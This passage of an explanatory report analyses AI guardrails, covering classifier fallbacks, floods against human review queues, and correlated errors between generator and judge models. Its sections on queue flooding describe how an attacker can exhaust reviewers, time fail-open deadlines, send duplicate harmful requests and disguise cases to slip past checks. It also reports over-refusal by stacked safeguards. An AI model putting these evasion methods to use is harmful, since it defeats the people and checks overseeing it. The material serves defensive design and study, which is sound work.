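Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to allow and what to block. It described harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It retrained the classifier on examples produced from the new rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve harmful or harmless purposes. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

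Most of the improvement is for healthcare workers and for everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Fable still sends many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to the weaker model, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research. The 85%, like the 5% at launch, is an average, so a virologist may have noticed no change.

Anthropic hasn't published how the update changed the number of misses, and the 85% figure gives almost no information about it. If one biology fallback in 10,000 had involved a harmful request, the total number of fallbacks would have fallen by about 85% whether the new classifier caught all of those requests or none. Making the classifier less sensitive could have produced the same drop as teaching it to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic retrained the classifier, so it plausibly did get better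 at this, but outsiders can't check without its miss rates on the same harmful requests before and after the update. Anthropic published miss rates for auto mode, so it could presumably publish them here too without revealing which requests get through.

### Verified access and Fable 5.2

Information about who is asking can improve a classifier's decisions. A hospital laboratory is less likely than an anonymous user to want a weapon, and it loses more when it gets a weaker answer. Both are reasons to let its requests through.

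Organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access to Mythos, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has a separate program for each field and expanded both shortly before it released Fable 5.2 on November 9. The cybersecurity program also offers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer restrictions.

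./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude Code to check their own product for security problems. Claude Code found one that needed a single-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it before it finished. The engineer complains that applicants to the cybersecurity program must wait several business days, show identification and give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be rejected. The engineer used GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, instead.

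The post is one angry account and doesn't name the Claude model. Its complaint about data may not apply to every model, since Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists Opus 5 as compatible with an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no data. The wait is a more serious problem, because a company that first learns about the program during a break-in can't get verified in time. Security teams therefore need to apply before an emergency. An engineer with one small fix to make probably won't apply.

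Verification isn't complete protection either, because an attacker who steals a verified company's login also gets its access. Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions under this policy.

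Fable 5.2 still relies on fallbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much they lower performance, because it includes one test of the same model with and without Fable's safeguards. On a set of scientific research tasks for agents, the model scored 74.6% with the safeguards (Fable 5.2) and 75.3% without them (Mythos 5.2), so they lowered the score only slightly. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists only the scores of Mythos 5.2, which most customers can't use.

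The fallback model now also depends on the subject. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8 and better at biology. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for riskier security work. As Fable improves, the gap between it and Opus 4.8 will widen, so users will lose more in answer quality each time a security request is wrongly flagged.

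## Flooding the people who review flagged cases

Claude Fable 5 can hand a flagged request to another model within seconds, at any hour. Other guardrails escalate doubtful cases to people, who can check an account's history or ask the user a question. But people are slow, and a company can't add reviewers within minutes the way it can add servers. Anyone who can get the guardrail to flag cases can therefore use up the reviewers' time.

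An attacker can flood reviewers without getting anything past the guardrail. The methods that make a guardrail flag harmless text would work, and openly borderline requests may be enough.

### Ten reviewers and 360 cases an hour

Suppose a company always has ten reviewers on duty, and each spends two minutes on a case, so together they can clear 300 cases an hour. If the guardrail escalates 240 an hour, they keep up. If an attacker triggers another 120 an hour, the total rises to 360 and the backlog grows by 60 an hour, or 1,440 a day.

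After a day of this, a new case waits 4.8 hours for a reviewer (1,440 / 300). After a week it waits about 34 hours. When the attack stops, the reviewers can clear only 60 more cases an hour than arrive, so catching up takes as long as the attack did. An attacker who is active every other day could keep them behind almost permanently.

The attacker can use a script to send each false case in a few seconds, while reviewing 120 of them takes four hours of reviewers' time. The company could hire two more reviewers per shift to handle 360 cases an hour, but the attacker could cancel out the added capacity by sending 60 more false cases an hour.

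An attacker can also slow reviews without exceeding the reviewers' capacity. The M/M/c model, a standard queueing formula, gives the average wait when cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. With 240 arrivals an hour, a case waits about 25 seconds for one of the ten reviewers. Adding 57 false cases an hour, for a total of 297, could eventually raise the wait to about 19 minutes, nearly 50 times as long. A wait of that length would end most chat sessions, though it would hardly matter to someone appealing a suspended account.

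### Fewer real cases in the queue

Suppose 12 of the 240 ordinary cases each hour, or 5%, are harmful. Adding the attacker's 120 false cases lowers the share to 3.3%. A reviewer who used to find a harmful case every 40 minutes now finds one an hour, and is likely to expect fewer and look less closely. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment similarly grew less careful.

We can only guess how far reviewers' accuracy would fall, but suppose they normally catch 90% of the harmful cases they open, and 80% during the flood. If they pick cases at random, they open 10 of the 12 harmful ones each hour and catch 8, compared with nearly 11 before. Almost two-thirds of that loss comes from cases nobody opens, and the rest from inattention. Hiring more reviewers would get the remaining cases opened but wouldn't reduce the inattention, because harmful cases would still be just as rare in the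 queue.

### What to do when the queue is full

When its review queue is full, a company must decide whether to allow or block the cases that have no verdict, as it must when its guardrail crashes.

The system can fail closed by holding every flagged case until someone reviews it. Nothing harmful gets out, but the 228 harmless cases that arrive each hour also have to wait. That delay helps an attacker who wants to make the service unusable.

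The review queue can fail open by releasing cases after a deadline. With a deadline of one hour, the backlog reaches 300 after five hours of the attack, and from then on about one case in six is released unreviewed. An attacker can fill the queue first and then submit something harmful. Tripling the false cases to 360 an hour would raise the unreviewed share to half. The attacker can also learn the deadline by timing how long the false cases take to come back.

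Reviewing a random sample makes it harder to predict which cases will get through, and gives the company a fair estimate of what the queue contains. The company still needs a default for the cases it doesn't sample. If it releases them, an attacker can send several copies of a harmful request. If reviewers check five in every six cases, an attacker who sends six copies has about a 67% chance of having at least one released without review.

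Ranking puts the most dangerous-looking cases first. In this example, even a mediocre ranking should bring all 12 harmful cases to a reviewer, because only the bottom sixth of the queue goes unread. But an attacker can make false cases look serious to crowd out real ones, or make a harmful case look trivial to keep it at the bottom. The second trick becomes riskier for the attacker if reviewers also open some low-ranked cases at random.

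A flood can also mislead a company that decides whether to hold or release unreviewed cases by comparing the expected harm of each choice. When 5% of cases are harmful, holding a case is better if releasing one harmful case is worse than wrongly holding 19 harmless ones. If the attacker's false cases lower the harmful share to 3.3%, the threshold appears to rise to 29, which makes releasing look more attractive. The correct threshold is still 19, because holding the attacker's false cases harms no one and real users still send 12 harmful cases and 228 harmless ones each hour.

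### How AI-written reports swamped curl

Two examples from outside AI companies show what happens when review queues are flooded. Neither flood began as an attack on a guardrail, so they are better evidence of how reviewers respond to pressure than of what a determined attacker would do.

A small team checks every report of a possible security flaw in curl, a free data transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The pressure* that the backlog keeps growing unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive.

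curl's bug bounty, which began in 2019, paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In most years, over 15% of reports were correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to review more than 20 reports for each real flaw. Many of the false reports came from language models. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines a report that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened.

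In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that a team of seven received three or four reports a week, which is few by the standards of a content filter. But assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people, so at that pace a handful of false reports is enough to overwhelm reviewers.

The team ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to submit invented flaws. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to the code-hosting service GitHub. Stenberg suspected the money was a big part of the problem. Money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

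Reports fell in February, but the team had changed two things at once, so it's unclear which change worked. The team also found that on GitHub it couldn't label false reports, publish them or block their senders directly. As Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026), curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

The volume then rose again, but this time the reports were good.

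| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About half the 2025 rate | Over 15% in most years before 2025 |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week by September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15% to 16% |
| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day | No figure given |

The spring share comes from a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). When asked on social media what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). The models had become good at finding bugs, and nearly every report now showed signs of AI help.

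Better reports made the queue harder to manage. The team could often dismiss an invented crash quickly, but a detailed and mostly accurate report takes longer to assess, and many turn out to describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security. If each one takes four hours, ten a day would occupy five people full-time. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg responds to people who suggest ignoring the reports by arguing that dismissing a real flaw because an AI found it would leave users vulnerable. A filter that removed only junk would therefore have solved curl's problem in 2025 but not in 2026.

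### Closing the inbox, then opening it

In July 2026 the team accepted no vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He ignored the one report sent to his private address. No emergency came up, and the maintainers rested and caught up on other work.

For curl's users, the pause was closer to failing open than to failing closed, because the software stayed in use while nobody checked reports of flaws in it. When the inbox reopened, Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, though he doubted it. He also expected a burst of saved-up reports with more duplicates than usual. The risk was tolerable because serious flaws in curl are rare. Before the pause, the team hadn't published a high-severity one since October 2023. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported one, and a pause that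 month could have done much more harm.

The October surge led to a more lasting change. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that since October 26 the curl team has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub and keep only high-severity and critical ones private. More than 90% of recent reports were low or medium severity, so the private queue should shrink to less than a tenth of its size.

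This lets outsiders share the work, though each report still takes as much work as before. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws before a fix is out, which Stenberg accepts because those flaws are "not terrible". The team had considered dismissing every low-severity report, but decided against it because other organizations can assign an official vulnerability number if curl refuses to, and the report would then come back.

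The new arrangement relies on people not understating severity. That is a safe assumption at curl, where reporters want credit and tend to exaggerate, but it would be a poor one for a guardrail, because a person hiding a harmful request wants it to look minor.

The flood hadn't stopped by mid-November. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted more than 50 public reports since the change. An Anthropic scan that curl had signed up for produced 45 findings in a single file. By then the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

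### A million reports to the CyberTipline

US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and passes the reports to police. Many reports start with an automated match, so police are often reviewing what software has flagged.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 report *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* drew on interviews with 66 people in industry, police work and civil society. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but their bigger problem was deciding which to pursue. Two reports might each describe a user who had uploaded a single file, with nothing to show that investigating one would uncover a child being abused and investigating the other would lead nowhere. The researchers wrote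 in Lawfare that officers believed they were spending time on the wrong reports and missing important ones. Ranking a queue doesn't help much if the cases arrive without the information needed to rank them.

Automation sometimes removed that information. Some companies reported a match with a known image without anyone opening the file, and under a 2021 court ruling, police could then need a warrant to open it. Leaving reports in the queue also risked losing evidence, because companies had to keep it for only 90 days at the time and had often deleted it before the police followed up.

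NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million of them, about a fifth, as "informational", meaning they contained too little information to act on or concerned viral images that people had already reported many times. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* puts the share at about half in 2023 and 22% in 2024, but attributes only part of the drop to better reports.

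The clearest example of a guardrail flooding its reviewers comes from Amazon, which scans public web data for known abuse images before training models on it. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate that the scan had produced 1,098,047 reports in 2025. When people later reviewed them, only 4,376 were real, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest. Its reports made up about 5% of all reports the CyberTipline received that year. Police couldn't act on any of Amazon's reports because they lacked location and suspect information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

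The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. That threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, because Amazon loses almost nothing by wrongly deleting a million harmless files from a huge collection. But it is a bad way to decide what to report, because each false report can take up an investigator's time. Reviewing a million reports at two minutes each would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. Amazon could have deleted every match and reported only those that a person had confirmed.

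According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them. The matches still have to be reviewed, but Amazon, which chose the threshold, now pays for the reviewing and so has a reason to choose a better one.

Reports about real users also caused problems. The Washington Times (2026) reports that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of the information needed to open an investigation. Meta (2026), which owns both services, acknowledges that it sent a wave of duplicate reports in mid-2025 after it expanded its scanning of Instagram. It also blames a coding error at NCMEC that sent low-priority reports straight to police task forces. Meta says fixing that error cut reports to the task forces about matters other than abuse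 images by about 45%.

In August 2026 NCMEC told the Senate that Amazon, Meta and six other companies had taken substantive steps to improve their reports. NCMEC had seen more usable reports from some of them early that year. This improvement doesn't yet show whether investigators now reach more children.

### Making false cases harder to send

A company can limit how many escalated cases each account can trigger. If the limit is two an hour, an attacker needs 60 accounts to trigger 120 cases in an hour. That stops an amateur, but accounts on a free service are cheap, and an attacker with enough of them can get around the limit, as in the GateDrain simulation. In October 2026 curl set a similar limit of two open code changes per contributor, as Stenberg reports in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Such a limit restrains one prolific contributor but does little against many people who each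 send one report.

Deposits make the sender pay for the reviewer's time. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. A $1 deposit, refunded if the case is genuine, would cost the attacker in the example $2,880 a day. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Deposits suit a guardrail even less, since a user whose harmless message gets flagged never asked for a review. They make more sense for appeals, which users choose to file.

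Using account reputation to prioritize reviews burdens honest users less. A company can review cases from old accounts with good records first, and hold cases from accounts that have repeatedly triggered false alarms. Stenberg wants reporting systems to consider account age and past behavior, although HackerOne's reputation system didn't protect curl during the bounty. A patient attacker can build up a good record or buy a stolen account. Counting flags against an account also punishes the victims of false-positive attacks, so the company should lower an account's standing only after a reviewer finds signs of intent.

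Grouping near-duplicates lets one review settle many cases. It could help a lot at the CyberTipline, where only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC automatically recognizes files that its staff have already labeled, and Meta combines reports of the same viral image. Discord, a chat service, told the Senate that it would combine its reports into 12-hour batches, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

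If the attacker's 120 cases were copies of ten originals, grouping would reduce arrivals from 360 to 250 an hour, which the reviewers could handle. But an attacker can use a language model to word every case differently. Grouping can also hide a real case among false ones. Two people may send the same image, one out of outrage and the other as part of ongoing abuse, so a reviewer who has judged the image still has to consider who sent it.

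Reserving review capacity for some users limits how many real users an attack delays. Suppose 180 of the 240 ordinary cases an hour come from established accounts, and the company sets aside seven of its ten reviewers for them. Those seven can clear 210 cases an hour, so established users see little delay. The other three can clear 90, but they receive 60 ordinary cases from new accounts plus the attacker's 120. Their backlog grows by 90 cases an hour, faster than the shared queue did, but the attack now delays 60 real users' cases an hour instead of 240.

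The reserve should depend on something the sender can't easily fake, such as the account's age, which takes time to build up. Reserving reviewers for cases that look urgent encourages attackers to make their false cases look urgent. Urgent cases from new accounts still need a way through. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, about one in 400, and a child in danger may well have opened an account that morning. A company could have one of the three remaining reviewers only skim the new accounts' queue for urgent cases, and hold the other cases until someone has read them.

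## When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it checks

Human reviewers see only what the guardrail flags for their queue. Suppose a coding agent misreads a request and prepares to delete the wrong folder. If the judge misreads the request in the same way, it will allow the deletion without sending it to a reviewer.

Neither failing open nor failing closed helps here, because the judge has returned a usable verdict. Users complain when a guardrail blocks too much, but they don't complain in this case, and the logs show a successful check. The system would stop this deletion only if the judge were down and the application failed closed, since it would then block everything.

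The problem can also be missing from the company's own statistics. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which one classifier both blocked harmful content and measured how much got through. Harmful content that the classifier consistently mislabeled as safe would pass the filter and go uncounted.

Judges may also be prone to approving wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on grading answers, and 60% to 65% of the three best models' errors were wrong approvals.

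### How often both fail

Let p be the generator's error rate, q the judge's error rate, and r the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0. If the two models always fail on the same items, r is 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of items on which both fail:

P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

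Unrelated errors would overlap on a fraction pq of items, and correlation adds the rest. If both models have a 5% error rate, unrelated errors coincide on 0.25% of items. With a correlation of r = 0.25, both models fail on about 1.4% of items, nearly six times as many.

| Correlation (r) | Both fail | Compared with unrelated errors | Generator's mistakes that the judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|
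| 0 | 0.25% | 1 time | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.73% | 2.9 times | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1.44% | 5.8 times | 71% |
| 0.43 | 2.29% | 9.2 times | 54% |

With r = 0.25, a judge that is right about 95% of all items catches only 71% of the generator's mistakes. A general test set would not reveal this, so a developer has to test the judge on mistakes that this generator makes.

Correlation also multiplies the number of shared errors by a larger factor as models improve. If both error rates fall to 1%, the errors coincide on 0.01% of items when they are uncorrelated, but on 0.26%, about 26 times as many, when r = 0.25.

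In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested programs written independently to do the same job and found that they failed together more often than chance would produce. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites that experiment and a result by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that shared failures can arise simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one item in ten is hard, and two models each get 41% of the hard items and 1% of the others wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 5%. Even if chance alone decides which hard items each model gets wrong, the two fail together on 1.7% of all items.

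### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face's. On Helm, they looked at 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

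These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so they aren't values of r. But a mistake gets past a judge when the wrong answers match, because a judge that reached a different wrong answer would still reject the model's.

When two models both got a question wrong, having the same developer raised their rate of agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two average models from one company would be expected to agree on about 62% of their shared errors, compared with about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Pairing highly accurate models from rival companies may therefore lead to agreement on a larger share of their joint errors than pairing average models from the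 same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for how often models would agree given their accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

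Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine favored models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

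Shared training data is one plausible cause. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the three large models as judges. In four of six comparisons, the judges strongly favored the versions trained on their own answers. The small models came from Mistral and Alibaba, so choosing a judge from a different company doesn't rule out this bias.

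### Judges with a different design

The models in those studies are now old, but newer judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with ordinary language model judges on 5,003 grading decisions that people had already made. Decision models choose from a fixed set of answers and report a confidence for each, without writing any text. The researchers expected this difference in design to produce different errors.

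The next test used the 84 errors about which each decision model was most confident. Three language model judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's wrong answers, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were unrelated to Jev's. For the Decider, they repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had graded 72 of the items in Jev's set, and they disagreed on 62 of them.

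The result is discouraging for guardrails in which a fast model decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a slower judge. The pair is more accurate than the slow judge alone only if the fast model gets some items right that the slow one would get wrong. With Jev as the fast model and the original three judges as the slow ones, the best combination beat the best single judge by only 2.0 percentage points, even with a threshold tuned on the test data. Other settings raised this to at most 2.7. Pairing them is still worthwhile for the savings, since the language model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

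Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models' errors would be more independent if claims were judged from the models' internal activity instead of their answers. They trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, on 15 open models and tested them on true and false claims. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases when judged by their answers. For pairs of probes, set to accept the same share of claims overall, the figure was 9.1%. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

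Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who built the two models.

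The gain was small partly because the probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, and at that rate even unrelated errors would often coincide. If both error rates were 5%, the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures by about a quarter, from 1.96% to 1.49%. Mixing families may therefore help accurate judges more than it helped these probes, although 1.49% is still about six times the rate that unrelated errors would produce.

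### Evidence from safety verdicts

Most of this evidence concerns questions and grading, not safety verdicts. Judging safety is different because a judge can often compare an action with a written policy without being able to do the agent's job. The closest evidence comes from Yang, who tested judges and a set of 174 fixed rules on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. In the table, an action counts as caught if the judge or rule set blocked it or escalated it to a person.

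| Checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if errors were unrelated | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 10.5%, 17.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Haiku and Opus together missed 29 actions, and Sonnet, added as a third judge, caught only three of them. The errors of Haiku and Opus had a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies helped little, as a DeepSeek judge's errors overlapped with the OpenAI and Claude judges' errors about as much as the Claude models' errors overlapped with one another.

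Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping, because their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven companies decide how two sentences relate logically and measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 2.9 independent ones on a collection of safety preferences.

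Averages like these can hide a weakness that every judge shares. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that seven safety judges all missed most harmful responses disguised in one particular way, although their other failures differed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, every model failed at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs suggested. To learn how often a whole panel fails, a developer therefore has to count those failures directly.

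A judge's safety verdicts may also depend on whether it shares a developer with the model it checks. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three judges score chatbot replies for psychological safety. The Gemini judge gave replies from Gemini models an average of 4.14, while the GPT-5 and Claude judges gave the same replies 3.16. Part of that gap may be general leniency, because the Gemini judge flagged only 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures, compared with 30.8% for the Claude judge.

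### Shared outages

Correlated outages have the opposite effect from correlated errors. If the judge and the generator go down together, there is no output to release. The application needs its fail-open or fail-closed default only if the judge goes down alone.

Suppose the judge is down for 1,000 requests in every million. If 80% of its outages also take down the generator, only 200 requests produce an answer that the judge can't check. The application lets those 200 answers through if it fails open and blocks them if it fails closed. Engineers call the 80% a beta factor, and a high one is good here because it leaves fewer answers unchecked.

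A developer who moves the judge to another company's servers to get more varied errors may lose the benefit of shared outages, because the judge will more often go down while the main model keeps running. The move can still be worthwhile. If both models have error rates of 5% and the move lowers the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, the judge catches about 4,750 more mistakes per million requests. If the judge's outages also become entirely separate from the main model's and the application fails open, another 800 requests per million go unchecked. Those contain about 40 mistakes, of which a working judge would have caught about 28. A developer who runs open models could avoid this loss by hosting both companies' models on the same servers.

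A provider can also switch models without any outage. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older version, Opus 4.8, handled 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that named the model. An application that doesn't record this field could be using a judge whose errors nobody has compared with the generator's.

### Making the judge's errors different

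Using a judge from another family makes sense only if it is accurate enough. Suppose the generator and a judge from its own family each have a 5% error rate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Switching to a judge from another family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 but has an 8% error rate would leave the rate of joint failures almost unchanged, at about 1.9%. The new judge would also make more errors of other kinds, such as blocking harmless actions.

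Giving the judge different information can help more, especially when both models lack the same fact. In the tests of Claude Code with vague requests, a judge from another company would also have had to guess the limits that users left out. Stating those limits sharply reduced the classifier's misses. Withholding information can also help. Anthropic, for example, hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that judges do especially badly on elaborately written wrong answers, which raised their confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9% in one setting.

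Fixed rules had the least correlated errors in Yang's test, but their developers had tuned them on part of the test collection and patched them after seeing failures in another part. On a third part, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud accounts, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules' errors were noticeably correlated with the judges'. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the checks, and someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to get past all of them.

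Better rules don't necessarily improve the whole system. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Rule writers should therefore start from the judges' misses. Actions that should never run are good candidates for new rules, because a rule can forbid them without interpreting the user's request.

Every added check can also block harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an older open model. In one test, the full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. The safeguards also tended to fail on the same harmful requests. For every pair, the overlap in failures was not measurably different from the overlap between two attacks on the unprotected model, and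 much of that overlap arose because some requests were easier to get through than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated failures make a second check less useful, but it still helps whenever it stops something the first one missed.

### Checking approved cases by hand

People can find shared errors by reviewing a random sample of the answers the judge approved. If the generator and judge each have a 5% error rate and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.25, a sample of 1,000 approved answers should contain about 15 mistakes, compared with about 3 if the errors were unrelated. A few days of review could show whether the two models share many errors. The company sets the sample size, so attackers can't flood the sample as they can a review queue.

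Random samples are much worse at finding rare harms. In the first section's example, the guardrail missed five harmful requests per million, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 approved requests to expect to find one.

A company can catch more false approvals by reviewing the least certain ones first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had accepted by certainty. In the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. This ranking needs no new human labels. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that language model judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident, so reviewers should also check some approvals that look safe.

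Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human review. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, both have made an error, and a program can detect this without being given the right answer. The check misses models that get both claims wrong, because their answers don't contradict each other. Safety verdicts would also need careful wording so that exactly one of the two claims is true.

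*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a panel of judges that passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the panels tested. Its developers note that people also find these responses hard to judge and disagree about them, so human reviewers don't provide a perfect standard either.

An escalation helps only if somebody reviews it. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those escalations counted as caught, but 9.8% if they didn't. GPT-5.5 looked like the best judge, but without a reviewer it was about as accurate as the others.

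### Several ways to refuse

Another approach is to make the generator harder to break, so the judge has fewer mistakes to catch. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that refusal in ordinary models can depend on a single pattern of internal activity. When they removed that pattern, the models answered many more harmful requests. They also found that six kinds of attack weakened the pattern.

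Coalson and Hong's training method finds this pattern, switches it off, and teaches the model to refuse without it. It then does the same with the next pattern the model relies on, keeping all the earlier ones switched off. The finished model has several internal pathways to refusal, so an attack that suppresses one should leave others working. They call this "fail-closed alignment". The term refers to backup pathways inside the generator, whereas a guardrail's default applies only when a verdict is missing.

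The six attacks succeeded against the trained models in an average of 1.6% of attempts. The models answered 88.5% of harmless test prompts. Some of these prompts deliberately resembled harmful requests, so the models would probably refuse fewer than 11.5% of ordinary prompts.

This training lowers p, but it doesn't necessarily lower r. If the generator's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5% while the judge's error rate stayed at 5% and the correlation at 0.25, joint failures would fall from 1.44% to 0.41%, but the judge would catch only about 18% of the generator's remaining mistakes.

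Extra pathways help when an attack suppresses a refusal the model would otherwise have given. They are unlikely to help when an agent mistakes someone else's folder for the user's and tries to delete it, because nothing about the request looks harmful to the agent. A judge with information about who owns the folder could still stop the deletion.
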